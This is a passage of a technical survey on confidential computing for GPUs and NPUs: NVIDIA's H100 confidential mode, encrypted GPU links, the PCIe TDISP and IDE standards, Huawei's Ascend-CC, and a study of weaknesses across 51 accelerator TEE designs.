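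Suppose the hospital rents a confidential VM with one H100 and wants to multiply the matrices A and B. Gu and colleagues reconstructed most of the following steps:

1. The GPU boots in confidential mode. Several small processors inside it start in turn, and each runs only firmware with NVIDIA's signature. The GPU closes most of its memory, the compute protected region, to the host, and hides most of its registers.
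2. The NVIDIA driver in the hospital's VM agrees on a secret with the GPU. The two sides derive 44 keys from it: 32 for the copy engines, six for the management processor, and six for a security processor called SEC2.
3. A program in the VM checks the GPU's certificates and asks NVIDIA's servers whether any of them has been revoked. It then compares the GPU's measurements, which fill 64 records, with reference values from NVIDIA. If everything matches, the hospital allows the GPU to accept work.
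4. The VM encrypts A and B and puts them in a staging buffer (or bounce buffer), an area of host memory outside the VM's protection. A copy engine fetches them, checks that nobody has changed them, and decrypts them into the protected region.
5. The kernel runs on unencrypted data. Once a compute engine has used the protected region, the hardware stops it from accessing any memory outside, so a faulty kernel cannot leave a copy of A where the host could read it.
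6. A copy engine encrypts the result C on its way out, and the VM decrypts it.

Gu and colleagues could not observe how CUDA handles steps 4 and 6 for a user's own data, so they inferred this from the keys CUDA requests and from how other data travels.

The H100 doesn't need a table of page owners like Graviton's, because one VM normally has the whole GPU and the driver that writes the page tables runs inside that VM. The hardware only has to block outside access to one large region of memory. Unlike Graviton, NVIDIA's design has to trust the driver, but it lets customers run existing CUDA programs unchanged, and the GPU's computing cores work as before.

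| Part of NVIDIA's system | Nearest precedent | Evidence of a connection |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory closed to the host | Graviton's protected region | Joint work with Graviton's research group, though NVIDIA also had its film protection |
| Key in the chip and signed reports | Graviton's endorsement key and quote | Joint work with the same group |
| Driver inside a CPU TEE | HIX's GPU enclave | Resemblance only |
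| Encrypted staging buffers | Data copying in Graviton and HIX | Resemblance only |
| One customer per GPU | HETEE and the Graphcore chip | Resemblance only |
| Encrypted links between GPUs | None of the designs compared here | On Microsoft's list in 2022 |

The similar use of staging buffers is weak evidence of influence, because CPU TEEs do not let devices read protected memory, which leaves few alternatives. The decryption method did change, since Graviton and HIX use small kernels, while the A100 uses SEC2 and the H100 uses encryption hardware in its copy engines.

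### Several GPUs in one protected system

When a model is too large for one GPU, the GPUs running it exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, and through switches called NVSwitches. On Hopper, NVIDIA supports this with a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns eight GPUs and four switches to a single confidential VM. NVIDIA says that this mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve performance, and that attestation covers the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs.

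The customer therefore has to trust the switches and the wiring between them. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who can intercept traffic on these links may be able to read or alter it. HETEE also sends data unencrypted across a private switch, but it adds a tamper-resistant box.

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts the links between GPUs. Gu and colleagues describe how such encryption can work in general. Each pair of GPUs needs its own keys, because one GPU is not allowed to read another's protected region. The sending GPU encrypts the data and places it in the small unprotected part of its memory. The receiving GPU copies it from there and decrypts it into its own protected region.

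Encryption becomes more important when customers share the switches. Yin and Wang explain that the host of a B300 system can divide its GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight and give each group to a different confidential VM. The host still manages the switches, whereas Hopper's mode would have given them to one customer. Confidential mode on the B200 also blocks multicast, in which a switch sends one message to several GPUs at once, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Separate keys for each pair of GPUs would explain this, since only one receiver could read each encrypted message.

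NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the same protection for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. It also advertises protection for a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, at close to unencrypted speed.

### What outsiders could and could not inspect

NVIDIA describes the system only at a high level. Gu and colleagues added logging to the open-source parts of the driver, intercepted calls from the closed parts to a cryptography library, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They tested a single H100 with AMD's confidential VMs, so their findings don't cover systems with several GPUs.

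Gu and colleagues first tested whether the H100 blocks the host from reading its registers. They read the 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned nonzero values. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 reads still returned values. NVIDIA does not publish what most registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether the visible ones are harmless, and they called on NVIDIA to explain them.

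They then identified six routes by which data passes between the VM and the GPU. The first route carries the driver's commands to the management processor and includes the unencrypted headers described earlier. A compromised host can find these headers easily because the command queue has a table of addresses whose first entry is the table's own address. The host can therefore search memory for a page that begins with its own address.

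Another weakness affects the clearing of memory. When a program frees GPU memory, the driver sends SEC2 signed commands to overwrite it. The host can read these commands but cannot change them. SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, and it reports completion through an unprotected value in host memory. By forging this value, the host might cause the driver to treat memory as clean before SEC2 has cleared it. Gu and colleagues do not report such an attack. The damage would probably stay within one customer's VM, because the GPU also wipes its memory in a reset before anyone outside the VM can read it.

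The driver also uses SEC2 to set up its encrypted command queues for unified memory. Here the host can change which commands SEC2 fetches, but SEC2 should reject any command without a valid signature.

The most important route carries the user's data, kernels and launch parameters. It is also the least visible, because CUDA and the GPU's firmware are closed-source. Gu and colleagues could not determine which processor signs the attestation report, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and another in its patents. They argue that this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU.

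### Encrypting the PCIe link instead of locking the route

HIX freezes the PCIe routing registers so that the host cannot redirect the GPU's packets to another device. Two PCIe standards now address the same problem with encryption. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects the packets on the link, and the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a confidential VM accepts and later releases a device.

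As Gu and colleagues describe it, the device first identifies itself with a certificate and measurements of its firmware. A trusted manager on the CPU, such as Intel's TDX module, checks this evidence and passes it to the VM for a final decision. If the VM accepts the device, IDE encrypts the traffic between them, and a bit in each packet marks it as trusted. The device may then read and write the VM's private memory directly.

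If a host reroutes the GPU's commands to another device, IDE prevents that device from decrypting the packets or forging a valid reply. Secrecy therefore no longer depends on keeping the route fixed, though the host can still interrupt the work.

The standards also cover two attacks that HIX excluded. Certificate checks detect a programmable card posing as a GPU, and IDE protects the PCIe link against injected packets. However, the GPU maker has to build in support, whereas HIX worked with any existing card. Gu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues describe both HIX and TDISP without deriving one from the other, so this too is a resemblance without documented influence.

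Giving the GPU direct access to the VM's memory would remove the staging buffers, which account for much of the slow copying on NVIDIA's GPUs. Direct access depends on the IOMMU, whose tables the untrusted operating system normally writes. In Intel's version, TDX Connect, the trusted TDX module controls the translations for private memory. AMD's version, SEV-TIO, uses a secure table that records each device's security attributes.

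Direct access also carries a risk, because a flaw in the GPU's firmware could expose any private memory that the VM has opened to the GPU. With staging buffers, the GPU receives only the data that the VM sends it.

The standards are ahead of the systems in use. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the CPU and the GPU must both support TDISP, and any PCIe switch between them must pass encrypted packets through. Wang and colleagues say the B200 has begun to support TDISP. But according to driver notes cited by Gu and colleagues, Hopper and Blackwell still used only staging buffers in early 2026. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added the kernel's first support for link encryption and device authentication. The B200 tests published that June still used staging buffers, and Yin and Wang left TDISP to future work.

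### Ascend-CC: protection through new firmware

Ascend-CC, the early version of GuardAIn, shows that an accelerator maker can sometimes add a TEE without changing the chip. It leaves the driver untrusted, as Graviton does, but doesn't need the host TEE that Graviton and NVIDIA's mode require.

Its main mechanism is a memory lock. All PCIe transfers to and from the Ascend 910A's memory pass through an address-translation unit on the chip. When the host starts a model, the NPU's own control processor deletes the entries that let the host reach the model, the data and the working memory. Decryption can begin only after the memory manager has confirmed the deletion. If the host interrupts the process, the confirmation never arrives and everything stays encrypted.

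The host still chooses the addresses for inputs and results, so it could give the model's own address as the place for results and then ask for a copy of what is stored there. Dhar and colleagues therefore have the NPU record the direction of every transfer, and the host may copy out only the model's encrypted output. The firmware also blocks debugging commands, which could otherwise expose the NPU's memory.

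The Ascend was well suited to this approach because it already had a hardware security module for keys, a translation unit under its own control, and general-purpose cores with AES encryption instructions. Dhar and colleagues expect the design to work on GPUs and other accelerators that run models as lists of tasks, but an accelerator without these parts would need new hardware.

#### Is the NPU really the only trusted part?

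Dhar and colleagues say that users need to trust only the NPU. Trusting the NPU includes trusting Huawei, which puts the root key in the chip and signs the firmware that does the locking and decrypting. A flawed firmware version with a valid signature would defeat the protection. The NPU derives its session keys partly from a measurement of the firmware, so users can at least tie a session to a firmware version they know.

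Dhar and colleagues assume that the cloud provider has a public key infrastructure, the system of certificates that lets users verify a genuine NPU. This fits badly with their assumption that the provider is one of the attackers. A provider that could decide which keys are genuine could certify a key of its own, pose as an NPU, and decrypt the hospital's scans. Users can avoid this by checking for themselves that Huawei signed the NPU's keys and relying on the provider only to deliver the certificates.

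The data's owner also has to approve programs without reading them, because the model's owner encrypts them. This is mostly safe, since results leave the chip encrypted with the data owner's key. But a dishonest model owner could make the model run longer for some scans than for others, and the host could learn about the scans by timing it. Dhar and colleagues exclude side channels, and this omission matters more when the owners of the model and the data distrust each other.

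Ascend-CC doesn't let customers share a chip. Dhar and colleagues argue that sharing is irrelevant for language models, because Llama models with 8 and 13 billion parameters filled more than 90% of the Ascend's 32 GB of memory. The cache of earlier tokens grows in proportion to the input's length, not with its square as they claim. Their argument also depends on how much memory the chip has. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller model's weights take 16 GB, less than a tenth of a B200's 183 GB.

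### Common weaknesses in 51 designs

Wang and colleagues find that many designs have poor attestation, rely on large amounts of trusted software, and have narrow compatibility. They also find that many are exposed to physical attacks, which the section on memory encryption covers.

They counted 44 accelerators that researchers had used to build or simulate these TEEs. Only three, one each from Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA, had complete attestation from the manufacturer. Researchers had added some attestation themselves to another seven, mostly FPGAs. The remaining 34 had none. These counts reflect the researchers' test equipment more than the market, because 18 of the 34 are NVIDIA products, mostly GPUs, and many are old, including the GTX 580 from the HIX experiments.

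The survey also lists GuardNN among the designs without a hardware root of trust, the protected key from which attestation starts. The FPGA prototype lacks one, but GuardNN's design gives every chip a private key and a certificate. The survey's overview also lists Intel SGX for Telekine, although Telekine keeps its trusted program on the user's machine. The totals are therefore better read as approximate.

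Missing attestation leaves room for malicious firmware. Wang and colleagues cite a recent attack on designs that leave the accelerator's driver unprotected, in which such firmware on the accelerator steals or alters the protected data. They also warn that attesting the CPU and the accelerator together, as is possible with TDX and the H100, may reveal the accelerator's identity and security settings to the CPU maker's verification service. They recommend separating the two checks or hiding these details cryptographically.

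They found 9,612 lines in NVIDIA's open-source driver that deal with confidential computing. About 3,000 of them handle attestation, and 2,500 each handle access control and encryption. They describe additions of this kind as large, but these lines are less than 1% of the driver's 1.4 million, all of which a customer's VM has to trust. Putting the driver inside the VM therefore adds far more trusted code than the protection does.

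Most of the 51 designs work with only one type of accelerator, and 40 support only one CPU architecture. Only 12 have public source code, so adapting the others to new machines would often mean rewriting them.

Wang and colleagues call TDISP "not a definitive solution" to these problems. It standardises the connection, but the accelerator's large driver remains in the VM and users still depend on the CPU maker's part of the attestation. If the CPU and the accelerator encrypt memory in blocks of different sizes, they must still re-encrypt the data they exchange. The standard cannot help accelerators already in use that lack the necessary hardware.

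### Who offers protected accelerators

Of the accelerators that customers can combine with their own confidential VMs, NVIDIA's are the best documented, and its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations all support this use. Wang and colleagues cover 51 designs, four of them industrial, and the H100 is the only accelerator among those four. The other three are Intel's TDX Connect, AMD's SEV-TIO and a similar extension from Arm, which add the CPU support needed to work with TDISP devices.

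Huawei and Graphcore are harder to classify. Wang and colleagues credit both with complete attestation, but the Huawei mechanism they cite is GuardAIn, which researchers built by modifying the firmware of an existing Ascend accelerator. GuardAIn shows what Huawei could offer, but not that customers can buy it.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute instead isolates a whole server node and depends on Apple's own chips and system software, according to Dhar and colleagues' comparison of existing systems. A company that designs both the processor and the accelerator doesn't have to wait for a standard between them, and Wang and colleagues recommend that such companies combine protections on both.

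AMD sells CPUs that support confidential VMs, but neither of the two AMD GPUs in the survey supports attestation. According to Wang and colleagues, AMD plans to build an open-source root of trust, such as Caliptra, into future GPUs.
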